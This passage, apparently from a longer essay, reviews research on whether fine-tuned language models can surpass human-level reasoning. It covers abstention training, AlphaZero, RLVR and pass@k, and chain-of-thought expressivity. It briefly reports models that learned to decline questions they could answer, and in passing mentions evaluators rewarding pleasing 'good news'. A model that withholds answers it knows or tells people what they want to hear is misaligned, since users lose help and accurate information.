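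Penalties for wrong answers can also make a model stop answering questions it could get right. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, trained a 1.5-billion-weight model on a mixture of easy and hard questions, with penalties high enough that answering everything lost points on average. Within ten training steps, the model's median probability of answering a set of 500 easy questions fell from 1 to less than 0.01. When forced to answer them, it was still right about 95% of the time. Losses on the hard questions had made it less likely to answer any question, and once it almost never answered, it received almost no reward that could reverse the change. The usual penalty for moving away from the reference model also became ineffective at that point. *KARL* (2026), another study of training against hallucination, describes a similar "abstention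 trap" and reports that rewarding only correct answers also eliminated abstention.

Che and colleagues avoided this problem by having the model answer every question and report its confidence during training. The deployed system then withholds any answer whose confidence is too low. With this method, the share of questions answered rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%.

A reward for "I don't know" can only strengthen a response that the model already gives. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), such a reward cut a small model's wrong answers to multiple-choice medical questions from 32.5% to 10.3%. The reward failed on open-ended questions because the model said "I don't know" too rarely for training to reinforce it.

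Together, these experiments show that fine-tuning can improve or damage a model's ability to recognise its own likely errors, depending on the reward. They all rely on questions with known answers.

### What AlphaZero shows about premise 4

Game-playing programs are counterexamples to the simplest version of premise 4, that a system can't surpass people without a concept of truth. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, given only the rules and the result of each game. Few people would say it had a concept of truth, yet it beat the strongest existing programs, and chess programs had already been better than any human for years.

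AlphaZero did, however, track whether a position was winning, and it had a procedure for correcting its initial assessments. For each position, its network gave a probability for each move and an estimate v of the final result. A search then looked ahead using the rules and generally found better moves than the network alone. Training brought the network's move probabilities closer to the search's choices and penalised (z − v)², where z was the actual result of the game. Damani and colleagues use the same kind of squared penalty for stated confidence. AlphaZero's success suggests that a system can reach superhuman performance by tracking truth without having a concept of it, but not that a system can do so without tracking truth.

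Chess also offered conditions that are rare elsewhere. The rules allowed AlphaZero to play millions of games quickly, and they determined the result of each one unambiguously. Parts of science come close to this, especially mathematics, where a proof checker can test whether a proof is valid. But a drug trial may take years, and a surprising result can mean that the theory is wrong, that an instrument is faulty or that the patients were unusual.

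Forecasts eventually have a definite result, and the squared penalty suits them well, but feedback is scarce. A forecast about 2040 can't be scored until then, and fifty forecasts about the same election provide much less feedback than fifty independent ones, because one surprise can make them all wrong. Strategy is even harder to learn, because a government that chooses sanctions over war never finds out how the war would have gone, and its opponents adapt to whatever it does.

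Where no quick check exists, developers can ask people to judge the system's work. But people may reward a plausible plan over a sound one, as the customers in the simulated shop rewarded good news. Models also fall short on such work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard the research group Epoch AI expects of its own employees.

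An optimist can reply that skills learned on checkable problems will carry over to problems that can't be checked. Damani and colleagues found partial transfer to new question sets, which is modest evidence for this, but all of those sets had answer keys too. AlphaZero doesn't settle the question, because it always had a reliable result to learn from.

### Noticing a mistake that nobody else can see

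A sceptic can use this gap to improve premise 4. An intellect that greatly exceeded people in virtually all domains would spend much of its time on questions nobody had answered. Nobody could tell it when it was wrong, so it would have to notice its own mistakes and look for evidence that could correct them. The sceptic can argue that doing this requires a concept of truth.

It is reasonable to demand this behaviour, but much of it needs only well-calibrated confidence. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3 and declining earns nothing. A system that is 60% confident expects to lose 0.6 points by answering, so it should decline. If an experiment could reveal whether its answer was right, it could answer only when it was right, for an expected score of 0.6. The experiment is therefore worth running if doing so deducts less than 0.6 points. At 99% confidence, the same experiment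 would raise the expected score only from 0.96 to 0.99, so it is worth at most 0.03 points. A system that simply compared these numbers would look for evidence only when it was unsure.

The calculation can give the wrong answer when the system's confidence is inaccurate. A system that states 99% confidence but is right only 60% of the time will skip the experiment to avoid losing 0.1 points. It will then lose an average of 0.6 points per question when it could have gained 0.5. The negative scores of the four models that Kalai and colleagues tested show that this kind of overconfidence was a practical problem even for leading systems.

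Calibration is not enough when the check itself is faulty. In the diamond vault example, a system trained only to match the camera's picture could be perfectly calibrated about the picture and have no reason to suspect that a thief had put a screen in front of the lens. To discover the theft, it would have to represent the diamond separately from the picture, treat the picture as evidence that might mislead, and look for other evidence, such as the reading from a scale under the diamond. Scientists do the same when they question an instrument, as does anyone who doubts a claim everyone else accepts.

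A system that could separate any claim from the evidence for it, including its own conclusions and its verifiers' verdicts, could do most of what people use a concept of truth to do. If premise 4 refers to this ability, it is plausible. But premise 3 then has to mean that no fine-tuned token predictor can learn the ability, and nothing in the training objectives establishes that. Training a model to predict text by unreliable witnesses already rewards it for distinguishing what they say from what happened.

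The sceptic can instead keep the strict concept, which requires a speaker to be able to check words against the world and so makes premise 3 true of a bare model. Premise 4 then means that a superintelligent system must be able to make such checks, and a system with sensors or laboratory equipment could make them even though the bare model can't. Neither reading makes both premises secure, so the sceptic needs evidence that training fails to produce the ability or that the rest of the system fails to supply it.

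## Whether reinforcement learning adds ability or only reliability

R1-Zero's large improvement on the AIME has two possible explanations. The model may have learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or it may have become more reliable on problems it already solved occasionally. If RLVR only makes models more reliable, the base model determines which problems they can solve, and the argument that human text sets a ceiling applies to fine-tuned models as well.

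### Measuring what a model can reach

Most researchers who study this question use pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. At k = 1 this is ordinary accuracy. If each attempt at a problem has an independent probability p of being correct, the chance that the problem counts as solved is:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

| Chance per attempt | k = 1 | k = 128 | k = 1,024 |
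|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 1% | 72% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 12% | 64% |
| 0.001% | 0.001% | 0.1% | 1% |

At k = 1, a model will almost always fail both a problem that it solves once in a hundred attempts and one that it solves once in a hundred thousand. At k = 1,024, it will almost certainly solve the first at least once and almost certainly won't solve the second. A large k therefore estimates which problems a model can solve at all, but not how useful the model is, because picking the correct answer out of the k still takes a verifier.

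Lucky guesses can inflate the estimate. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed at random would be right 0.1% of the time and would appear to solve 64% of the problems at k = 1,024. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) checked for lucky guesses by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that the models seldom solved. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the base model produced at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the RLVR-trained model to 23 of 25. Lucky guesses are less of a risk on programming tests, since code seldom passes every unit test by chance.

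### Why a problem that is never solved teaches nothing

R1-Zero's training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), scores each answer by its advantage, which is how many standard deviations its reward lies above or below the group average. A tiny number added to the standard deviation prevents division by zero. Take two problems with four answers each, where a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0:

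| Rewards | Average | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

GRPO changes the weights in proportion to these advantages. The first group therefore makes the correct answer more likely, but the second changes nothing because every answer's reward equals the average. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, call the second kind a zero-advantage group and point out that the problems a model most needs to learn from are the most likely to produce one.

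The result depends on the algorithm and on all-or-nothing rewards. If a program that passes three of ten tests earns more than one that passes none, the model can learn from a group in which every program is wrong. An algorithm that gives wrong answers a score of −1 and doesn't subtract the group average can also learn from such a group, but only what to avoid.

### The case for a ceiling

Yue and colleagues compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and questions about images. For mathematics, they tested Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights and several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion weights, on six benchmarks ranging from GSM8K to the AIME. The trained models did better with only a few attempts at each problem, but as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them on every benchmark. On Minerva, a set of quantitative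 science problems, the 32-billion-weight base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points with 128 attempts.

Yue and colleagues also measured how likely the base model was to write the trained model's solutions, and found them within the range of what it already tended to produce. They conclude that reasoning ability after RLVR comes from the base model and stays within its limits. Distillation, in which a model trains on a stronger model's written solutions, did extend the range of problems a model could solve. Their conclusion is about current RLVR methods, and they suggest that longer training, or interaction with an environment over many turns, might overcome the limit.

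Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, followed individual questions instead of averages. They define a model's empirical support as the set of questions for which it produces at least one correct answer within a given number of attempts. One of their subjects was ProRL-1.5B-v2, the product of an unusually long RLVR run. Its starting model was not a true base model, because it had already trained on R1's written solutions. With between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts at most questions, the results were:

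| | Solved after RLVR | Not solved after RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| **Solved before RLVR** | 2,388 | 175 |
| **Not solved before RLVR** | 48 | 793 |

The model gained the ability to solve 48 questions and lost the ability to solve 175. All eight trained models in the main comparison lost more questions than they gained. In a separate test with one starting model and one dataset, supervised fine-tuning kept or widened the range of questions the model could solve on all six benchmarks, while RLVR narrowed it on four.

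The same experiments produced large gains in reliability. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, where connected points in a network must have different colours, single-attempt accuracy rose from 12% to 96%. With 2,048 attempts, the starting model and the trained model both solved every puzzle. On puzzles about counting animals' legs, single-attempt accuracy rose from 4% to 28%, but with 1,024 attempts the starting model solved 40% and the trained model 30%.

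*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that RLVR improves arithmetic by changing the final output probabilities, while leaving the model's internal representations of reasoning errors largely unchanged. This is some evidence for a ceiling on what reinforcement learning can add.

Even if RLVR only improved reliability, it could make new tasks feasible. Suppose a task requires solving ten of the graph-colouring puzzles in a row, with no check in between. If the attempts are independent, the starting model, which solves a single puzzle 12% of the time, would complete the task about once in 1.6 billion tries (0.12¹⁰). The trained model, which solves a single puzzle 96% of the time, would complete it about two times in three (0.96¹⁰).

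### How training loses solutions

Although the reward doesn't favor forgetting, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trace the lost questions to training on problems that the model can already solve. In a typical run, a model makes eight attempts at each problem. If one succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1/8. At that rate, pass@256 is 1 − (7/8)^256, which is about one part in 700 trillion below 1. More training on that problem can't raise pass@256 noticeably, but it keeps concentrating probability on the solutions that come up most often.

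Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on a set of mathematics problems, going through the set 20 times. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, its average single-attempt accuracy on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. During training, the model began to solve some problems that the base model had failed in 256 attempts, but it stopped solving a larger number of others. Total pass@k can therefore fall even when a model has learned something new.

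Chen and colleagues then trained only on problems on which all eight attempts failed. A model could learn nothing from these with GRPO, but they scored wrong answers −1, which can push a model away from its failed attempts. Training this way raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

A model may also stop finding a solution while still being able to carry it out. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (Zhou and Li, 2026) uses Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player can make 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9 with 4 × 9 − 5 − 7 or 4 × 7 + 5 − 9. A computer can list every solution, so Zhou and Li could measure the share a model found in 320 attempts. Between steps 50 and 275 of one run, a 3-billion-weight model's single-attempt accuracy rose from 5.1% to 28.5%, while the share of solutions it found fell from 33.7% to 11.1%.

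The trained model rarely tried one kind of solution. When Zhou and Li supplied the first number and operator, its rate of completing that kind rose from 1.8% to 21.2%. The model could still do the arithmetic but rarely started that way. Blending some of its layers with weights from step 50 of training recovered part of the variety in its solutions without reducing accuracy.

These losses matter most for the system question. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) observes that sampling many answers and checking them helps most on problems the model rarely solves. Those are the problems it risks no longer solving after reinforcement learning. A developer who plans to combine a model with search and a verifier may therefore prefer a less accurate model with more varied answers.

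### Rare answers and impossible ones

The word "ceiling" suggests that some answers are impossible for the base model. Strictly speaking, almost none are. A language model gives each possible next token a score z and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

P(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

The exponential of any finite number is positive, so every token has a probability above zero, and so does every text of finite length. A solution of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 1/2, has a probability of only about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹. A probability can still be zero because of rounding, rules that forbid certain tokens, or samplers that discard unlikely ones. Yue and colleagues, for instance, sampled only from the most likely tokens that together made up 95% of the probability.

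RLVR therefore can't produce an answer to which the base model assigned zero probability. This fact is uninformative because, by the same standard, an untrained network could already write any proof that fits within its length limit. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even choosing tokens at random would eventually produce a correct solution. Their argument depends on the base model succeeding within 128 or 1,024 attempts, few enough for a laboratory to run.

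The ceiling therefore depends on how many answers are sampled. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem once in 10,000 attempts. Each such problem has only about a 10% chance of counting as solved at k = 1,024, so most would appear to be out of reach. But a training run that sampled a million answers to such problems would produce about a hundred correct ones to reward. Even 1,024 failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of about 0.3%. Anyone who says that a problem is beyond the base model's ability should also say how many attempts the model had.

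### Models that learned to solve new problems

The best evidence against a practical ceiling comes from a puzzle language that no model could have seen. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a text format for the factories and wrote new puzzles. One family of puzzles required a factory that accepted any tape containing a given sequence of colours. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights solved none of the 100 test puzzles, with 128 attempts at each.

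Ordinary GRPO made no progress, as the zero-advantage result predicts. Sun and colleagues then rewarded the model for the share of test cases each factory handled correctly. This reward stopped helping after about 100 steps, with fewer than one factory in 10,000 fully correct. But the model now had enough to learn from when they switched back to the all-or-nothing reward. Its success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

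If training can take a model from no successes in 12,800 attempts to almost no failures, the ceiling puts little practical limit on training. This is true even if the starting model might have solved a puzzle in a million attempts, as a defender of the ceiling could argue.

On a harder family of puzzles, however, partial credit never led to a complete solution. In another experiment, models trained to write simulations of bouncing balls learned to combine features they had practised separately. Their success rates on several combinations rose from near zero to between 60% and 70%. But they almost always failed on cases that needed a different kind of solution, such as a ball whose path repeats exactly. *OMEGA* (2025), an earlier study of mathematics problems, also found accuracy near zero in most settings that required a new strategy. These failures matter because a superintelligence would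 have to find new strategies as well as combine old ones.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, studied combination more directly. They taught an 8-billion-weight Llama model 25 functions that transform a string of characters, each with a meaningless name such as func_16. Suppose f adds "x" to the end of a string and g reverses it. Then f(g("cat")) is "tacx", while g(f("cat")) is "xtac". A model that knows both functions still has to apply them in the right order and keep track of the intermediate result.

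Yuan and colleagues then used RLVR to train the model on problems that combined two functions, and tested it on functions it had not seen combined. Its accuracy rose from about 5% to about 30% on three-function problems, and from 1% to 15% on four-function problems. Training on single functions alone left accuracy on both near zero. Training the Llama model on the string problems also helped it with combined problems in Countdown, if it had already learned the basic skills for that task.

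Yuan and colleagues also tried rejection fine-tuning, which collects correct solutions and trains the model to predict them token by token. Trained this way on the same two-function problems, the model never exceeded 2.6% accuracy on three-function problems. This is evidence against describing RLVR as the old predictor plus a filter, since filtering followed by ordinary next-token training did not have the same effect.

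Nobody outside the company knows exactly what Llama's pretraining text contained, so it might still have included something similar. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) avoided this doubt by pretraining their own model on chains of symbol-rewriting steps. After reinforcement learning, the model solved new problems that the pretrained version rarely solved even with far more attempts. Rejection fine-tuning again helped at first and then levelled off.

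*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (Cheng, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found that the outcome depended on what the model had learned beforehand. The models answered questions about invented people by combining facts stored in their weights with facts in the prompt. One 1.5-billion-weight model first learned the two skills separately through supervised fine-tuning. After RLVR on combined questions, it kept a clear lead over the version without RLVR, even at k = 512. Another model had trained on combined questions from the start. RLVR improved its single-attempt accuracy, but the version without RLVR had caught up by k = 32. The two results match the two sides of the debate, even though the architecture, task and reinforcement learning data were the same.

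### Moving the limit with a teacher

Cai and colleagues tried to raise the limit. They first had each of five models, with 7 or 8 billion weights, attempt every training problem 256 times to find problems near the edge of its ability. They then fine-tuned the model on a teacher's worked solutions to 20 problems, ten just inside the edge and ten just outside it, before applying GRPO. Three such rounds raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points.

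The five starting models had left 538 test problems unsolved, counting each model's failures separately. After training with the new method, the models solved 226 of these but failed on 38 that they had solved before. Training on rewards therefore does not have to narrow the range of problems a model can solve, although ProRL-1.5B-v2 lost more than three times as many problems as it gained.

But this is weaker evidence for reinforcement learning alone than for combining it with a teacher. The teacher supplied reasoning that the model had not produced, and Yue and colleagues had already found that distillation can extend a model's range. The main comparison doesn't separate the teacher's contribution from that of GRPO. On one of the five models, ordinary RLVR reached a higher pass@256 than the combined method on two of the three benchmarks. Relying on a teacher also limits the method as a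 path to superintelligence, because a teacher can help a weaker model catch up but can't supply solutions to problems that nobody has solved.

### Three starting points

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the question of whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities has no general answer, because the effect depends on where the model starts. Qu proposes two measurements. Full-solution support is how often the model produces a complete solution within an affordable number of attempts. Primitive coverage is how well it performs each step when someone tells it which step to take. They distinguish three cases:

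- **Amplification:** the model can perform the steps and sometimes produces full solutions. RLVR makes those solutions more frequent, and most of the gain appears at small k.
- **Composition-limited:** the model can perform the steps but hardly ever puts them together. RLVR can teach it to do so if it succeeds at least occasionally during training.
- **Acquisition-limited:** the model lacks one or more of the steps. It needs other training before RLVR can help.

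Qu tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, ignoring any carry. Starting from 48213, F gives 82134, and G then gives 12134. Each problem required two to four operations, including both F and G. The results for Qwen3-1.7B, the largest of three small models, were:

| Training before RLVR | pass@1, before and after | pass@64, before and after |
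|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, G and 100 mixed examples | 6% → 45% | 18% → 48% |
| F, G and 300 mixed examples | 75% → 99% | 89% → 100% |

In the second row, the model performed each operation almost perfectly on its own, but RLVR taught it nothing about combining them. With a hundred mixed examples, the model produced a few complete solutions, and RLVR then raised both pass@64 and pass@1. In the last row, the model already solved most problems, and much of the gain was therefore in reliability.

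Google's Gemma-3-1B, another of the three models, had also learned only the separate operations and solved none of the test problems, but RLVR raised its accuracy to 48%. Qu's records showed that it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, and those few successes were apparently enough to start the learning.

This helps explain some contradictory results. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that RLVR did not teach models to combine skills unless their supervised training had included some combined examples, and notes that this conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' findings. But Yuan and colleagues' model could probably solve some two-function problems from the start, since rejection fine-tuning needed correct solutions to learn from. Yue and colleagues' findings mostly concern amplification, because their base models could already solve many of the test problems.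 *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey of the field, similarly attributes many of the conflicts to differences in how well the base model already suits the task.

Qu's experiments support the first measurement better than the second. Some models that were never trained on G alone learned to use it inside longer sequences, but still failed almost completely when tested on it by itself. Qu accepts that no one has yet shown that primitive coverage predicts anything that full-solution support doesn't. The experiments do establish that RLVR helped only when the model could reach some reward.

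A requirement for occasional success, unlike a fixed ceiling, lets a model improve in stages. Practice on two-function problems made three-function problems solvable often enough to earn rewards. *Composition-RL* (2026) found the same pattern in mathematics. Training on pairs of linked problems raised accuracy on chains of three from 40% to 69% in a 4-billion-weight model and from 58% to 78% in one with 30 billion. AlphaZero got such stages by playing against itself, because one of two equally weak players usually wins. A sceptic can still argue that some scientific discoveries have no easier version to practise on and give no partial credit along the way.

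### What small models can show about frontier training

Most of these experiments used models of about 1 to 32 billion weights, and many used artificial tasks. R1-Zero's base model had 671 billion weights, and its training lasted thousands of steps, compared with 150 in Qu's experiments. But the mathematics of pass@k, zero-advantage groups and the softmax applies at any size. Even a 4-billion-weight model that learns to solve puzzles it never solved before is enough to refute the claim that RLVR can't add ability in practice.

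The balance between gains and losses is much less likely to carry over to larger models. In Wu and colleagues' comparisons, the two 14-billion-weight models gained 8 and 16 questions and lost 23 each, compared with ProRL's loss of 175. Larger models may keep more of the questions they could solve before this training. But the models also differed in their training, and the larger ones already solved nearly all the mathematics questions, which left little to gain.

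Model size doesn't settle the dispute within the range that researchers have tested. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (Ma and Anand, 2026) tested models of up to 32 billion weights on writing programs from simpler operations. It found that supervised fine-tuning supplied the ability to combine operations, and that reinforcement learning maintained this ability but did not extend it to longer combinations. Composition-RL's positive results came from models of nearly the same size. The tasks and the earlier training seem to matter more than a difference of a few billion weights.

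Frontier training may go further, because a stronger base model solves more problems at least occasionally and so receives rewards on harder ones. A large company can also give it more attempts, partial credit and a long sequence of problems graded by difficulty. But rewards are rarest on the hardest problems, and no teacher exists for them. The new mathematical proofs of 2026 show that fine-tuned models, together with the systems around them, can solve problems that people had failed to solve, but not how much of that ability came from reinforcement learning. To find out, researchers would need to give the base model and the trained model the same large number of attempts, but the leading American companies don't release the base models behind their strongest systems.

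## Limits of producing an answer one token at a time

A fine-tuned model still writes its answers one token at a time, however much ability training adds. Sceptics argue that this limits the model in two ways. It can do only so much calculation before it has to commit to the next token, and a long answer gives it many chances to make a mistake, any one of which may ruin everything after it. Neither argument depends on whether the model has a concept of truth, so both could hold even if premise 3 is false.

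### What a model can calculate in a single pass

Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks built from a fixed stack of layers. To choose a token, the model runs the text through the stack once. Each layer works on every position in the text at the same time and passes its results to the next. A longer question adds work within each layer but doesn't add layers, so a 32-layer model does 32 rounds of calculation in sequence whether the question has ten words or ten thousand.

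Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, describe what this rules out. Earlier proofs had placed transformers that answer immediately inside a class of problems called TC⁰. These are the problems that a circuit of fixed depth can solve, using a manageable number of simple gates that each compare a weighted sum with a threshold. The class includes adding and multiplying long numbers. But most complexity theorists believe that it excludes many problems in which each step depends on the result of the one before, such as:

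- working out where each of five cups ends up after a long series of swaps
- deciding whether a route exists between two junctions on a map of one-way streets
- solving a large system of linear equations

Researchers strongly believe that TC⁰ excludes these problems, but nobody has proved it. The limit also concerns inputs of unlimited length, so a particular transformer might handle every cup game of up to 50 swaps but fail on longer ones.

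### Writing the steps down

A chain of thought gets around the limit. In the cup game, the model can write down the order of the cups after each swap. If the cups start as ABCDE, swapping the first and third gives CBADE, and swapping the third and fifth then gives CBEDA. Each line depends only on the previous line and the next swap, so a single pass can easily compute it. The text acts as a memory, and the model runs through all its layers again for every new token.

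Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much this helps as the number of intermediate tokens grows with the length of the input, n:

| Intermediate tokens | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Slightly more at most, and still not the one-way streets |
| About n | Anything a machine with a fixed number of internal states can do, including the cup game |
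| About n² | The one-way streets as well |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

For an input of 1,000 tokens, the middle three rows correspond to roughly ten, a thousand and a million intermediate tokens. The last row is the usual definition of what computers can solve efficiently. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) notes that a transformer with no bound on its chain of thought can simulate any Turing machine, the standard idealised computer. Producing one token after another therefore lets the model go beyond the limit of a single pass.

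These results use a slightly idealised transformer, and they show only that suitable weights exist. Training may not find them. Merrill and Sabharwal also warn that running a large model for a polynomial number of steps is probably impractical.

Models that answer immediately fall well short of what the theory allows. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a dictionary that paired common words with whole numbers between −99 and 99, then a list of words whose numbers they had to add. DeepSeek-V3, answering immediately, couldn't reliably add more than six numbers. R1, which reasons before answering, could add more than a hundred. Adding a list of numbers is within TC⁰, so the theory doesn't explain DeepSeek-V3's failure. Writing out the steps evidently helps even with problems that a single pass could solve in principle.

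### Malach's theorem

A transformer that could carry out a calculation still has to learn it. Malach (2023) proved in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* that a model can learn any efficiently computable function through next-token training if the training text includes the intermediate steps. The theorem holds even for linear predictors, which are far simpler than transformers and choose each token by comparing weighted sums of the tokens before it.

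On its own, a weighted sum can't even tell whether exactly one of two bits, a and b, is 1. If the sum passes the threshold when either bit is 1, it also passes when both are. One intermediate token, c, solves the problem:

c = 1 if a + b ≥ 2, otherwise 0

answer = 1 if a + b − 2c ≥ 1, otherwise 0

When both bits are 1, c is 1 and the second sum is 0, so the answer is 0. When only one bit is 1, c is 0 and the second sum is 1, so the answer is 1. Any computer program can be broken down into steps of this kind.

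Intermediate steps make learning easier because the training text contains the right value at every step. Learning one long calculation becomes a series of small problems, each about as hard as fitting a line. In Malach's example, parity, the model must say whether a hidden selection of n bits contains an odd number of 1s. The usual training methods need on the order of 2ⁿ steps to learn this from questions and answers alone, or about a thousand trillion steps for 50 bits. A linear predictor can learn the task efficiently when the training text includes a number of intermediate tokens proportional to log n.

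Malach also trained a simple network with 775 million weights to multiply four-digit numbers. The network had no attention mechanism, the part of a transformer that relates tokens to one another, and its training examples spelled out the multiplication procedure. It got 96.9% of the products exactly right on pairs of numbers it had not seen in training, compared with a published figure of 5.3% for GPT-4.

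### Where the steps would come from

The theorem guarantees that a suitable dataset exists but not that anyone can obtain it. In the proof, the dataset comes from simulating a program that already computes the function, so the model learns a calculation somebody could already perform. Malach concludes that if some computer program could achieve AGI, a next-token predictor could too, in theory, given the right data. For superintelligence, the right data would be something like a written record of superintelligent reasoning, and no such record exists. Malach acknowledges that data with long chains of steps may be costly or even impossible to get.

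The amount of data could also be enormous. The length of each training text is polynomial in the program's running time, which sets almost no practical limit. For an input of n = 1,000 tokens, a chain of n² tokens has a million tokens and one of n³ has a billion. The model also has to learn each step more accurately as the chain gets longer. To keep the chance of any error in 10,000 tokens below 1%, Malach's proof requires an error rate of one in a million for each token. Even then, the guarantee covers only inputs of the same length and kind as those in training.

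Human text supplies some of the steps, but a published proof usually leaves out the failed attempts and much of the routine working. RLVR is another source because the model writes its own steps, though Qu found that the model has to reach a correct answer at least occasionally. Malach's theorem therefore rebuts the claim that next-token training inherently can't produce some computable skill. A sceptic can still argue that nobody can supply the training data.

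### The compounding-error argument

Malach's requirement of ever greater accuracy for longer chains is close to a well-known objection by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who favours systems built around a model of the world. LeCun presented it in 2023 on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". If a model gets each step right with probability p, it gets n steps in a row right with probability:

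P(success) = pⁿ

With p = 0.99 and 100 steps, the probability of success is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. With 1,000 steps, it is about 0.004%. For any p below 1, success becomes very unlikely if the task is long enough.

Sinha and colleagues turn the formula around to find the length of task that a model completes with probability s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Chance of completing 100 steps | Steps completed half the time |
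|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 |
| 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 |

Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks negligible on a test of single steps, but it makes feasible tasks ten times longer. LeCun's formula therefore also shows why gains in reliability matter, as the row of ten graph-colouring puzzles did.

The calculation assumes that the chance of error is the same at every step, whatever happened earlier, and that the model never repairs a mistake. Suppose instead that a model with 99% accuracy catches nine in ten of its errors and redoes those steps correctly. Only one step in a thousand then stays wrong, and the chance of completing 100 steps correctly rises from 37% to about 90%. But if the share of errors it catches stays fixed, that chance still falls as the number of steps grows, and at 1,000 steps it is back to 37%.

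### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues tested the assumption of a constant error rate with a version of their adding task in which the model received one word at a time and kept a running total. They gave it the dictionary and exact instructions, so it needed no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first step. But when the best of them, Qwen3 with 32 billion weights, answered without reasoning first, its chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns.

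The errors were not independent, which made matters worse than LeCun's formula implies. Accuracy on each step fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the model's earlier answers to contain a chosen share of mistakes. The more mistakes the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Larger models were more accurate after a long, correct history, but their own errors still made them less accurate. One might expect this of a system trained to continue text, since the most likely continuation of a record full of mistakes is another mistake.

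Fine-tuning appears to have changed this. Versions of Qwen3 trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering were just as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training on rewards may have made the models aim for success instead of the most likely continuation. They also offer the simpler explanation that the software deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model approached each turn afresh. Removing the history also helped models without this training. Asking them to check their own answers didn't fully solve the problem.

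In tests that allowed reasoning, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers in one go with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If GPT-5's errors had been independent and impossible to correct, its result would imply about one error in 10,000 steps. These were models from 2025, and adding numbers is much simpler than most long tasks, but the results show that error rates can vary widely among systems that all write one token at a time.

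### A million steps without a mistake

A system can also correct its model's errors. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves. In earlier tests, leading models that wrote out the whole solution succeeded with up to five or six disks and then failed almost completely. The 2025 paper used 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves.

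Their system, MAKER, made a separate call to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for every move. Each call supplied the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and the model returned one move and the resulting position. *LEAD* (2026), which studies the same puzzle, explains that discarding the earlier steps prevents errors from building up in the text the model reads.

MAKER repeated each call until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If the model gives the right answer with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong one, the right answer wins a vote with a required lead of k with probability:

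P(right answer wins) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

If p = 0.999, the chance of a million correct moves in a row without voting is less than one in 10⁴⁵⁵. Requiring a lead of three votes cuts the chance of an error on any one move to about one in a billion and raises the chance of completing the puzzle to about 99.9%. MAKER solved it without an error.

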